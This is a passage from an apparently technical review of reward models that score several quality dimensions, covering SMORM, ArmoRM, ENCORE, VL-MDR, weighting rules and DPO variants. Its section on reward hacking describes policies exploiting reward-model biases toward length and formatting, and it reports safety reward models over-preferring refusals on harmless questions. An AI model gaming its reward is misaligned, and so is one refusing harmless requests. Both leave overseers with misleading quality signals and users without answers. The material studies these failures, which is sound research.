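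Wang and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Their best Bradley–Terry reward model raised the policy's score on the first version of Arena Hard from 55.7 to 58.6, while an earlier five-dimension reward model lowered it to 49.3. The earlier model was built on the older Llama 3, so the number of outputs may not explain the drop. Changing the algorithm had a much larger effect. With REINFORCE, which estimates the expected reward from other responses to the same prompt, the same Bradley–Terry model produced a policy that scored 85.0.

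### A first attempt to use the written justifications

Wang and colleagues also used the annotators' justifications, which average about 100 words, to train a judge model. It read both responses, wrote a justification and then stated which was better. The training data included up to three people's justifications per pair and showed each pair in both orders.

This model scored 88.1% on RewardBench. An otherwise similar model trained to output only the winner scored 90.0%, so training on the reasons made the verdicts less accurate. Both did much worse than the models that score each response separately, and the researchers suspect that comparing two responses at once is a harder task.

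The model with justifications did slightly better on the harder chat pairs, which most resemble the training data, scoring 82.2% against 80.0% for the model without them. Its lower overall score came mostly from maths and code, where it scored 84.9% against 90.9%. Having up to three justifications per pair also helped, as accuracy on the harder chat pairs was only 71.7% with one.

Wang and colleagues propose that a model can infer why one response is better more effectively on its own than by imitating people's explanations. They also warn that they had few examples and gave annotators little guidance on what to write. In about half of the justifications, the sentence naming the better response did not include the word "because". Training a model to copy a justification's wording is also an indirect way to learn from it, because the loss gives as much weight to a stock phrase as to the discovery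 of a wrong date.

### Training on preferences and dimension scores together

HelpSteer2-Preference combined the two kinds of label one after the other. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained on both at once. Their method, SMORM, gives a single language model one output for overall preference, with weights $w_S$, and a set of outputs for the dimensions, with weights $W_M$. It minimises the sum of two averages, over a set of preference pairs $D_S$ and a set of scored responses $D_M$:

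$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D_S}\Big[\log \sigma\big(w_S^\top f(x,y_w) - w_S^\top f(x,y_l)\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{D_M}\Big[\big\lVert W_M^\top f(x,y) - s \big\rVert^2\Big]$$

The two datasets can contain entirely different prompts and responses, so the shortage of human dimension scores doesn't limit the number of preference pairs.

A trained model offers three possible rewards. SMORM-F uses the preference output alone, SMORM-L uses the mean of the dimension outputs, and SMORM-M averages the preference and dimension scores. SMORM-F is the most interesting because it ignores the dimension outputs once training is over. Any improvement over an ordinary Bradley–Terry model must come from what the dimension scores did to the shared part of the network. (SMORM-M has an awkward feature. Dimension scores have a fixed scale and preference rewards do not, so the balance between them depends on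 how widely the preference rewards happen to spread.)

Joint training on preference pairs and dimension scores improved both kinds of output in every main comparison on RewardBench. The preference pairs came from Unified-Feedback, and the dimension scores came from either UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 assigned them, or HelpSteer2, where people did.

| Base model and data | Preference output, trained alone | Preference output, trained jointly | Dimension outputs, trained alone | Dimension outputs, trained jointly |
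|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 pairs, GPT-4 scores | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 pairs, human scores | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 pairs, GPT-4 scores | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 pairs, human scores | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

The jointly trained models saw more responses as well as more labels, which could explain part of the improvement. A smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model avoided this problem by using HelpSteer2 scores only for responses that also appeared in the preference pairs. Adding those scores raised the preference output from 65.8% to 69.6%. So dimension scores can give a small reward model useful information that the choices don't provide, even when nobody uses the predicted scores.

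Zhang and colleagues also report that their 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same HelpSteer2 scores, 89.0% to 88.8%. However, the smaller model was also trained on 40,000 preference pairs, from which a small additional network learned how much weight to give each dimension for each prompt. With equal weights, apparently the same 7B model scores 79.9%, so the learned weighting seems to add about 9 points. The 70B model was also dated, since Wang and colleagues had already reached 92.4% with five scores and a newer 70B base model. The comparison shows that cheap preference pairs can make up for a much smaller model, but not that dimension scores can.

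### Resistance to reward hacking

A common argument for predicting several scores is that it makes reward hacking harder. A policy can raise a single reward by exploiting one feature the reward model overvalues, such as length. If the policy must also raise predicted correctness and coherence, the same trick has to work on several scores at once. However, the reward model computes all the scores from the same internal state, so a single trick might well raise them all.

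Zhang and colleagues tested SMORM on prompts unlike those in its training data. They trained 2B reward models on a preference dataset called Skywork80K, with HelpSteer2 scores for the responses the two datasets share. They then optimised policies against these models on prompts from Unified-Feedback, using either PPO with no penalty for drifting from the starting policy or best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes up to 405 responses to a prompt and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. A separate 7B reward model, called the gold model, measured true quality. Reward hacking would appear as a rising reward and a falling gold score.

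SMORM's gold score rose in both tests, and SMORM-F did about as well as SMORM-M. Each alternative did poorly in at least one test. ODIN, which learns quality and length as separate rewards, improved slightly in best-of-n sampling but got worse during PPO. A method that keeps training the reward model to generate text had the opposite problem. Combining the scores of separately trained preference and dimension models worked during PPO but did worse than the preference model alone in best-of-n sampling, apparently because the dimension model was weak. With 7B reward models, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model no longer showed clear hacking on these prompts, though SMORM still had higher gold scores.

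These results are only as reliable as the gold model, which is flawed. Liu and colleagues appear to have tested the same model on RM-Bench, where it chose the correct response only 35.3% of the time when the wrong one was longer or more heavily formatted. Guessing would give 50%. A policy could therefore earn a higher gold score by writing longer, more heavily formatted answers that are no better. The gold model had also trained on all of Unified-Feedback, so it was scoring familiar data, but that doesn't correct its stylistic bias.

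Two further checks provide only limited evidence. GPT-4o, an independent judge, preferred the policy trained with SMORM-F to the one trained with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward in 75.7% of comparisons, and preferred the latter in 23.8%. However, the test prompts came from Unified-Feedback, which the reward models had trained on, so the check doesn't cover unfamiliar prompts. The instructions to GPT-4o also listed level of detail among the qualities to reward. Zhang and colleagues also found that SMORM-F improved the policy on all five HelpSteer dimensions, while the ordinary reward improved only complexity and verbosity. But those scores came from SMORM's own dimension outputs, so a policy that had learned to fool the shared network could look good on all five.

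Work on image generation suggests a more modest benefit. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes models that learned to satisfy an automatic check for the requested objects by producing bare, simplified pictures. Adding a second reward from a model of human preferences made the scenes richer and delayed the problem, but the shortcuts could still dominate after long enough training. The paper therefore recommends stopping early. The two rewards came from separate systems, which should make them harder to exploit at the same time than several outputs of one network.

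### What SMORM's theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the preference output works so well by itself. Write $r_s$ for the preference output and $r_m$ for the average of the $K$ dimension outputs. Theorem 1 states that, once both sets of output weights have reached their best values, every response satisfies

$$r_m(x,y) \ge c\, r_s(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

When the preference reward is high, the average predicted dimension score cannot fall below a certain level. The theorem assumes that $f(x,y)$ is bounded and varies in every direction, and that the preference reward and the dimension scores do not, on balance, move in opposite directions.

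Ranking responses by preference reward $r_s$ may not give the same order as ranking them by average dimension score $r_m$, because the theorem only sets a minimum for $r_m$. Suppose $c$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 1. A response with a preference reward of 4 must have an average dimension score of at least 1, and a response with a preference reward of 2 must have at least 0. Their actual averages could be 1 and 3, so the response with the higher preference reward would have a much lower average dimension score.

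The constant $c$ can also be zero. It is proportional to the total correlation between the preference reward and the dimension scores, which the theorem assumes is at least zero but the proof treats as positive. If the total is zero, the floor is $-\varepsilon$ for every response, regardless of its preference reward. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't show that a higher preference reward always means a higher floor. Assuming a positive total correlation, which is realistic for HelpSteer2, would fix this.

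The error term is a more serious problem. Up to a factor of $K$, the proof sets

$$\varepsilon = \frac{B}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\,\lVert E \rVert$$

where $B$ is the largest size $f(x,y)$ can have and $\lambda_{\min}$ measures how much it differs between winners and losers in the direction where it differs least. In a list of thousands of overlapping features, that can be very little. With $B = 10$, $\lambda_{\min} = 0.0001$ and $\lVert E \rVert = 0.1$, for instance, $\varepsilon$ is 100. Dimension scores run from 0 to 4, so a floor near −100 rules out nothing. The paper gives no measured values for $c$ or $\varepsilon$, and without them we can't tell whether the bound has any content.

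The last factor, $\lVert E \rVert$, is the size of the part of the dimension outputs that is unrelated to the preference output. It is zero only when every dimension output is a multiple of the preference output, in which case the dimensions add nothing. The more distinct information the dimensions carry, the weaker the guarantee. The proof also takes the internal representation as given, so it would apply equally to two sets of outputs added to a frozen network and cannot explain why training the two sets together helps.

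A second theorem in the paper gives a more plausible reason: extra labels make the estimates of the shared weights more precise, which makes both outputs more precise. This assumes that one set of shared weights is right for both tasks and that there is enough data to find it. The experiments suggest that the tasks are compatible within limits. Giving the dimension loss ten times its usual weight made the preference output slightly worse than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Giving it a hundredth of its usual weight made the dimension outputs slightly worse than those of a model trained on dimension scores alone.

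### Correctness, length and mislabelled outputs

A reward model's correctness score should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, whatever their length. In RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues tested this on Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, an NVIDIA model trained on HelpSteer2's five dimensions, by plotting its correctness and verbosity scores for short and long versions of right and wrong responses. The four kinds of response should have formed separate clusters. Right and wrong responses did separate on safety questions, but they overlapped heavily in maths and code.

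Liu and colleagues conclude that the model struggles to separate correctness from other factors. A simpler explanation for some of the overlap is that the model could not tell which solutions were right, since having an output for correctness doesn't enable it to check a proof. Consistent with this, the model's accuracy on RM-Bench was 87.5% on safety but only 59.8% on maths and 59.4% on code.

Zhang and colleagues compared nine reward models on RM-Bench. Nemotron was the most accurate (56.1%) when the wrong response had the more elaborate style, but the least accurate (81.0%) when the right response did. A model that simply gave long answers lower scores would show the same pattern.

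Zhang and colleagues then examined the individual outputs of their own models. For each RM-Bench pair, they subtracted the wrong response's score from the right response's score. A correctness output should give a positive difference every time. A verbosity output should give a positive difference when the right response is more elaborate, a negative one when the wrong response is, and about zero when the styles match.

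| Output | Training | Right response more elaborate | Same style | Wrong response more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Dimension scores only | −0.32 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Correctness | Joint | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Complexity | Dimension scores only | 0.90 | 0.17 | −0.56 |
| Complexity | Joint | 0.26 | −0.02 | −0.30 |
| Verbosity | Dimension scores only | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Verbosity | Joint | −0.30 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

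In the model trained only on dimension scores, the correctness output did not track correctness. On average, it was higher for the plainer response, whether right or wrong, and showed no difference when the styles matched. The verbosity output hardly responded to length, while the complexity output did. Joint training with preferences largely fixed the correctness output, which was then higher for the right response by the same average amount whether that response was plainer than the wrong one, less plain, or matched in style. This is the best evidence that training on preferences can improve a dimension output. However, individual pairs varied a lot around these averages, and the jointly trained models in the main comparisons still scored only 54% to 64% on RM-Bench.

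Unless the published table has a sign error, the verbosity output gave higher scores to shorter responses. A developer who trusted the label and gave verbosity a negative weight to discourage padding would therefore have rewarded longer responses.

Another approach is to find the outputs first and name them later. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) applies principal component analysis, which finds the main independent directions in which data vary, to ordinary preference data. It turns each direction into a reward output without using dimension scores, then tests the outputs on attributes such as humour and scientific rigour. Different outputs did best on different attributes. With 100 outputs, some will do well on any attribute by luck, so the paper's comparison with randomly generated outputs is essential. This method at least names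 outputs by how they perform on test pairs, whereas an output trained on verbosity scores is named after the scores it was supposed to predict.

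## Combining dimension scores into one reward

To train a policy on several dimension scores, a developer usually combines them into one reward. The aggregation rule can decide which response wins. In the Suez record, response A scored 4 for accuracy, 2 for completeness and 4 for concision, and response B scored 1, 4 and 1. With equal weights, A averages 3.33 and B averages 2.0. With weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, A gets 2.6 and B gets 3.1, so the same annotator scores now train the policy to prefer a thorough answer with the wrong year over a correct one with a gap.

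Often the choice of weights doesn't change which response wins. A beats B under any weights that give completeness less than 60% of the total, and if A had also been more complete, it would have won under any positive weights. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, counted how often two dimensions favour opposite responses, leaving out ties. In HelpSteer's human scores, helpfulness conflicted with correctness in 2.7% of pairs, with coherence in 6.7% and with verbosity in 22.6%. A developer who penalises verbosity faces a conflict in the other 77.4%. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4's helpfulness scores conflicted with its scores on each of the other three dimensions in 16% to 19% of pairs.

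A developer could badly misjudge the balance between helpfulness and correctness and hardly notice when ranking existing responses. The same mistake is riskier when training a policy, because the policy can drift toward responses that do well on the heavily weighted dimension and badly on the other.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights give safety the same weight for a question about explosives as for a maths problem, though it matters much more for the first. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) addressed this with ArmoRM, a reward model described in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (the first author is not the Wang of the HelpSteer papers). They froze an existing Bradley–Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters and fitted 19 dimension outputs on top, using a mix of human and model scores from eight datasets. They then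 trained a small network, called a gate, to choose the weights.

The gate takes the frozen model's internal state at the end of the prompt and returns nonnegative weights $g_k(x)$ that add up to 1. The weights don't depend on the response, so both responses to a prompt get the same weights, and a policy can't change them by what it writes. The researchers trained the gate with the Bradley–Terry loss on ten preference datasets. The model can therefore measure only what the dimension scores cover, and it learns from the preferences how much each measurement counts.

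Most of the 19 outputs gave higher scores to longer responses, and a gate that can't use negative weights would pass this bias on to the reward. ArmoRM therefore subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from every dimension first:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_k g_k(x)\,\big(\hat{s}_k(x,y) - \lambda_k\,\hat{s}_{\text{verb}}(x,y)\big)$$

The researchers chose each $\lambda_k$ so that the corrected score had zero correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. Suppose the model predicts completeness scores of 4 for B and 2 for A, verbosity scores of 4 and 1, and $\lambda_k$ is 0.5. The corrected completeness scores are 2 and 1.5, so B's lead falls from 2 points to half a point. B deserved some of that lead, because it needed the extra words to cover the effect on trade, but the correction can't distinguish useful length from padding. The correction also removes the correlation only on average and only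 for responses like those in UltraFeedback, so the correlation could return if a policy learns to write differently.

On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model it was built on and 89.3 for NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model. Its largest gains over the Bradley–Terry model were on reasoning, from 86.4 to 97.3, and on the harder chat pairs, from 65.1 to 76.8. Several newer models have scored higher. The published comparison doesn't include a version with fixed weights or one without the verbosity correction, and the parts added to the Bradley–Terry model were trained on extra data, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the gate.

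Later work gives mixed evidence on gates. SMORM's learned weighting seemed to add about 9 points, but only compared with giving verbosity and complexity the same weight as correctness, which is a poor choice for almost any prompt. A gate has less to correct when all the dimensions are worth rewarding.

### Weights from entropy

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, set the weights without training anything. They worked on safety, where the dimensions were ten rules such as avoiding discrimination and respecting privacy. Llama3-70B-Instruct scored both responses in about 70,000 pairs on every rule, and the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict those scores. For each rule they then calculated the entropy, which measures how evenly the scores spread over the possible values. If a share $p_k(z)$ of responses gets score $z$ on rule $k$, the entropy and the weight are

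$$H_k = -\sum_z p_k(z)\log p_k(z), \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

with $\tau = 2$ by default. A rule that gives nearly every response the same score has low entropy and gets a high weight. The effect is mild. With five possible scores, entropy can't exceed 1.61, so the largest weight is at most 2.2 times the smallest.

The formula is based on Li and colleagues' finding that rules with higher entropy were less accurate, meaning that their scores less often favoured the response people had preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on the other, though each figure comes from only ten rules. The researchers suggest that a rule with evenly spread scores is close to random guessing.

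That explanation confuses spread with noise. A rule that gives every preferred response a 1 and every rejected response a 0 is always right, yet its scores are spread as evenly as two values allow. A second rule that gives every response a 1 has zero entropy and never distinguishes between responses, yet ENCORE would give it 59% of the weight and the perfect rule 41%. This particular mistake is harmless because a constant score can't change a ranking. The paper's theorem shows that training with the Bradley–Terry loss leaves a rule's weight near zero if the rule does not score better responses higher than worse ones. But it links this result to entropy by defining a "maximally entropic" rule as one with that defect, so it doesn't show that high-entropy scores are noisy.

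The pattern may still hold for safety rules scored by a model. Most responses break no rule, so a wide spread of scores could well mean that the rule was too unclear for the model to score reliably. The pattern probably doesn't hold for general quality. In HelpSteer2, for example, coherence would probably get one of the largest weights because its scores vary so little, even though agreement between annotators on it was low.

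ENCORE did beat the alternatives on RewardBench's safety tests. The table gives accuracy for two base models, with the same ten rules throughout.

| How the rules were combined | Llama 3.1 8B | FsfairX Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One rule picked at random | 76.4% | 78.1% |
| Random weights | 84.2% | 80.6% |
| Equal weights | 85.5% | 77.7% |
| Gate that depends on the prompt | 86.0% | |
| ENCORE | 88.5% | 83.1% |

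With the first base model, a trained gate was only half a point better than equal weights. Most of ENCORE's 3-point lead over equal weights came from one of the five tests, Do Not Answer, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With the second base model, random weights beat equal weights by nearly 3 points, so differences of this size can occur without a good theory of weighting.

The models' main weakness, which no weighting fixed, was that they too often preferred a refusal to an answer on harmless questions that sound dangerous. ENCORE with the first base model preferred the answer only 72.4% of the time, compared with 95.6% for GPT-4o acting as a judge. All ten rules concern safety, and changing their weights can't make up for the lack of a rule that rewards being useful.

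### Choosing the dimensions first

When there are many dimensions, most are irrelevant to any given prompt. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, built a reward model for images and text, VL-MDR, that picks three of 21 dimensions for each prompt and ignores the rest. If someone asks how many ships are in a photo of the Suez Canal, it might pick object counting, object location and scene.

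Three small networks share one 7-billion-parameter model. From the image and question, the first predicts how relevant each dimension is, and a mask $m_k$ is set to 1 for the top three and 0 for the others. The second, also using only the image and question, produces an importance $u_k$ for each dimension. The third reads the response and produces a score $s_k$. The reward is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_k \alpha_k\,\sigma(s_k), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{m_k\,e^{u_k}}{\sum_j m_j\,e^{u_j}}$$

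If the three chosen dimensions have importances of 1.5, 0.5 and 0, their weights are 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14.

Training adds three losses with equal weight. One is a standard classification loss for predicting which dimensions are relevant. The other two use the same formula, applied once to the scores on the relevant dimensions and once to the overall reward. For a difference $\delta$ between the two responses and a label $y$ of 1 (the first is better), −1 (the second is better) or 0 (a tie), it is

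$$\ell(\delta, y) = \begin{cases} \max(0,\; 0.3 - y\,\delta) & \text{if } y \neq 0 \\ \delta^2 & \text{if } y = 0 \end{cases}$$

Under this formula, the loss is 0.2 when the right response leads by 0.1 and zero when it leads by 0.3 or more, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the lead widens. The formula also uses ties, for which it pulls the two scores together.

The overall preferences came from seven datasets, some labelled by people and some by models. Three large vision-language models produced all the dimension labels by choosing the relevant dimensions for each question and comparing the responses on them. Of 414,000 pairs, Chen and colleagues kept the 321,000 on which the three models agreed with one another and with the original preference. This gives clean labels but removes many of the close cases in which the choice of weights would matter most. Even before filtering,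 all three dimension judgments matched the overall judgment in 64.3% of pairs, so no reweighting of those three could have changed the winner in those pairs.

An experiment on 200,000 pairs measures each part's contribution separately, using overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a test of reward models for images and text.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One overall score | 64.6% |
| 7 broad dimensions, with labels and selection | 67.1% |
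| 21 outputs with selection, but no preference labels for each dimension | 68.7% |
| 21 labelled dimensions, no selection | 69.8% |
| Full VL-MDR | 70.8% |

Selecting dimensions added 1 point, and the preference labels for each dimension added 2. The other 4 points of the gain over a single score came from having 21 outputs and learning which to use for a question, which didn't require those labels. This supports flexible weighting more strongly than it supports collecting judgments on each dimension. Accuracy was highest with three active dimensions and fell when the model used more.

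Trained on all the data, VL-MDR scored 73.1% on the same benchmark, about the same as the best earlier open reward model (73.0%). On MM-RLHF-Reward Bench, it led by more, with 85.3% against 82.3%. It also ran in less than half the time of a judge model with similar accuracy. But on the safety part of a third benchmark, it scored 51.2%, while two other reward models scored about 90% or more. A mask could cause a failure like this by leaving out a safety dimension, because even a very bad score has no effect if its dimension isn't selected. The 200,000-pair experiment used a different benchmark, so it doesn't show whether the mask caused this failure.

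### What a weighted sum cannot select

ArmoRM, ENCORE and VL-MDR all end with a weighted sum, and for a given prompt a weighted sum can never select some reasonable compromises. Suppose a policy can write three responses:

| Response | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 4 |
| E | 2 | 2 |

All three are on the Pareto front, because switching from any one to another lowers at least one score. With weight $w$ on accuracy and $1-w$ on completeness, C gets $1 + 3w$, D gets $4 - 3w$, and E always gets 2. The totals for C and D average 2.5 whatever $w$ is, so at least one of them is always 2.5 or higher, and E never has the highest total. This happens because the midpoint between C and D, (2.5, 2.5), is better than E on both dimensions. A Pareto front that bends inward like this is called non-convex.

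*ParetoHqD* (2025) raises this as a problem for language models trained on several objectives, and also points out that very different responses can get the same total. With equal weights, C and D both get 2.5, so the reward doesn't distinguish an accurate but incomplete response from a thorough but muddled one.

The Tchebycheff rule can select E. It starts from an ideal score $z_k$ on each dimension, here 4, and picks the response whose worst weighted shortfall is smallest:

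$$\min_y \; \max_k \; w_k\big(z_k - s_k(y)\big)$$

With equal weights, C and D each have a worst shortfall of 1.5 and E has one of 1, so E wins. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) reports that this rule can reach every part of the front if the weights are varied, but that the maximum makes training slow because the formula has sharp corners where the worst dimension changes. A smoothed version worked best on strongly non-convex fronts in *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a resource allocation benchmark, but the ideal scores had to be estimated during training. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) found that, in small test environments, the Tchebycheff rule did better than an ordinary weighted sum in one experiment and worse in another.

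A threshold is simpler. If a response must score at least 2 on both dimensions, only E passes. Thresholds also prevent a high score on one dimension, such as completeness, from making up for a failing score on another, such as accuracy. They need scores with a fixed meaning, which dimension predictions are meant to have, unlike Bradley–Terry rewards. However, a predicted accuracy of 1.9 fails and 2.1 passes, even though the reward model's error may be much larger than the difference.

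A strict order of priority ranks responses by accuracy and uses completeness only to break ties. It picks C here, so it doesn't help E, and it would rank a response with an accuracy of 4 and a completeness of 0 above one with an accuracy of 3 and a completeness of 4. Predicted scores make this worse because they almost never tie exactly (3.71 and 3.72, for example), so completeness would almost never count. Developers who want a priority order have to round the scores or treat everything above a threshold as equal.

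A policy that writes C half the time and D half the time averages 2.5 on both dimensions, so averages alone give no reason to prefer E. But a user who gets only one response has a reason to prefer E, because C and D each fail badly on one dimension. The choice of rule doesn't matter when one response is best on every dimension, since every sensible rule picks it. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which uses the Tchebycheff rule to improve the software around AI agents, found a single design that was best on both objectives in one of its benchmarks.

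### Who sets the weights

Developers can choose the weights themselves, which lets anyone inspect and criticise the choice. But equal weights rarely give dimensions equal influence, because a dimension's effect on the ranking depends on its weight times how much its scores vary. In HelpSteer2, coherence has little effect because almost every response is coherent. Helpfulness and correctness measure nearly the same thing, so including both counts it twice.

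Users could supply the weights instead, because someone writing an essay on shipping and someone checking a date want different things from the same prompt. Developers can train policies for a range of weights in advance, as Tsoi and Dönmez did, and let people pick. But most people would struggle to say whether they want completeness at 0.3 or 0.4. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses target scores on the HelpSteer2 dimensions and picks the response whose predicted scores are closest to the target. A target suits verbosity much better than a weight, because users can ask for a medium amount of detail rather than as much or as little as possible. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), users steer with examples. As the share of examples favouring an answer over a refusal rose, the reward model got better at recognising when to answer and worse at recognising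 when to refuse.

ArmoRM's method, fitting the weights to overall preferences, avoids asking anyone for numbers. In its simplest form, with $\Delta_k$ for the difference between the two responses' scores on dimension $k$, it assumes that

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \Delta_k\Big)$$

and finds the weights that best predict the choices. The Suez pair shows why one comparison isn't enough. Its differences are +3, −2 and +3, so accuracy and concision always enter together as $3(w_{\text{acc}} + w_{\text{con}})$. Weights of (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) make exactly the same prediction. If accuracy and concision differed by the same amount in every pair, a million comparisons would reveal only the sum of their weights. To identify all $K$ weights, the data need at least $K$ patterns of differences, none of which is a combination of the others.

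Dimensions are seldom perfectly correlated, so their weights can usually be identified in principle, but in practice the estimates are usually poor. If two dimensions have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of each estimated weight is roughly $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.943 in HelpSteer2. If the differences in these scores between compared responses are equally correlated, a developer needs about nine times as many comparisons to estimate the two weights with the same precision.

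A poor estimate of the weights can still predict the data well. If both dimensions improve by 1, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give a difference of 1, and so do weights of 0.9 and 0.1. But if the first dimension falls by 2 and the second rises by 2, the differences are 0 and −1.6. Pairs with such conflicts are rare in the data but could become common once a policy is training against the reward, so it makes sense to collect more of them. Unscored qualities can also distort the weights. If annotators like length and nobody scored it, the weight on completeness will include some of the effect of length, and more data of the same kind won't correct this.

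### When nobody has scored the dimensions

Fitting weights requires someone to have scored the dimensions first. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) ask how much one could learn about several objectives from overall comparisons alone. They let the annotator say that the first option is better, that the second is better, that they are equally good, or that they are incomparable because each is better in some way. Standard practice often discards incomparable pairs. For instance, some of the near-ties that HelpSteer2-Preference dropped may have been pairs in which each response was better in some way.

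Their model extends Bradley–Terry. Let $\delta$ be the list of differences between the two options on $d$ objectives. Each answer gets a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \delta_k$ |
| Second is better | $-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \delta_k$ |
| Equally good | $\alpha$ |
| Incomparable | $\gamma\sqrt{d}\,\text{std}(\delta) + \beta$ |

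The standard deviation is large when the objectives disagree. For the Suez pair, with $\gamma = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0$, the model assigns a probability of 44% to "A is better", 46% to "incomparable", 10% to "equally good" and 1% to "B is better". An ordinary preference label would be just "A is better".

Even with the extra answer "incomparable", comparisons don't reveal each objective. Drago and colleagues prove that comparisons can identify the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, they can also identify the pair up to an unknown scale for the conflict between them, but not which objective is which. With three or more, infinitely many different sets of objectives produce exactly the same answers. These limits apply even to perfect data, because the proof assumes unlimited comparisons, objectives that are linear in known features, and enough variety in the pairs. For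 $k$ features, enough variety means at least $k(k+1)/2$ distinct patterns of differences, or 15 for five features. Fitting the model is also harder, because "incomparable" answers can leave training stuck at a suboptimal solution.

The consequences for a trained policy are less severe, because a policy that is best for the recovered sum is also best for the true sum. With two objectives, any policy that is best under some positive weighting of the recovered objectives is on the true Pareto front, but the method may miss parts of that front. The guarantees are weaker for three objectives and almost absent for more than three. The paper demonstrates the method only in a small grid world, so nobody yet knows how consistently people would use the "incomparable" answer for chatbot responses.

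Another option is to tell annotators which weights to use. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attaches a list of weights to each comparison and learns a separate reward for every objective from the answers. The Suez pair would get the label "A" under equal weights and "B" under (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), and the two labels together would give information about completeness that neither gives alone. However, it seems unlikely that people could weight completeness at exactly 70% when comparing two essays. Asking them to score completeness directly seems easier.

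## Dimension scores in direct preference optimisation

DPO trains on a winner and a loser. A developer could add up the dimension scores and make the response with the higher total the winner, but that reduces the scores to a single choice again. Other methods keep more of the information by using the scores to decide how far apart to push two responses, specify what kind of response the policy should write, rank several responses at once, or choose which pairs to label. In one comparison with the same scores and the same number of labels, the best use of the scores beat the worst by 1.3 to 2.3 points on every test.

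### Turning a score gap into a margin

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract an amount $\Delta$ inside the DPO loss. The further the winner's score exceeds the loser's, the larger $\Delta$ is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{offset}} = -\log \sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l) - \Delta\big)$$

If the policy's implicit reward $h$ is 0.5 higher for the winner than for the loser, the loss is 0.474 with an offset of 0 and 0.974 with an offset of 1. The slope of the loss, which sets the size of the update, rises from 0.38 to 0.62. The policy therefore learns more from a decisive win than from a narrow one, even when it already ranks both pairs correctly. The loss is still 0.69 when the winner's lead in $h$ equals the offset, and it keeps falling as the lead grows, so the offset is not a hard requirement.

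DPO with an offset uses the margin loss from HelpSteer2-Preference, with the policy's implicit reward in place of a reward model's score. For reward models, multiplying the loss by the preference strength worked better than using that strength as a margin inside the loss, so an offset may not be the best way to use a score gap.

The scale of the offset also needs care, because $h$ is $\beta$ times a log ratio. With $\beta = 0.1$, a lead of 1 means that the policy has raised the winner's probability relative to the loser's by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, compared with the reference model. A change of only about 5% per token over 200 tokens is enough to produce this factor.

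An offset based on total scores still hides conflicts between dimensions. In the Suez record, A scores 3 points higher than B on two dimensions and 2 points lower on the other, for a total lead of 4. A response that led by 1, 1 and 2 points would get the same offset. The offset also applies to each response as a whole, including its good passages, whereas 2D-DPO scores parts of a response separately.

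*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) sets a margin for each pair using the policy's own implicit rewards instead of annotator scores. The margins are larger for pairs the policy separates clearly and smaller for ambiguous pairs, which are more likely to have wrong labels. This may help with noisy data, but the method can't distinguish two responses of similar quality from two that the policy wrongly considers similar, which annotator scores could do.

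### Correcting one dimension with the others

In *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a similar offset to balance dimensions. Their method, multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), trains on preferences about one dimension and adjusts the loss with rewards for the others.

To derive the loss, suppose a developer wants to maximise a weighted sum of rewards and has preference labels for dimension $k$. As in ordinary DPO, the best policy satisfies

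$$h(y) = w_k r_k(x,y) + \sum_{j \neq k} w_j r_j(x,y) - c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Solving for $r_k$ and putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula for dimension $k$ cancels $c(x)$ and leaves

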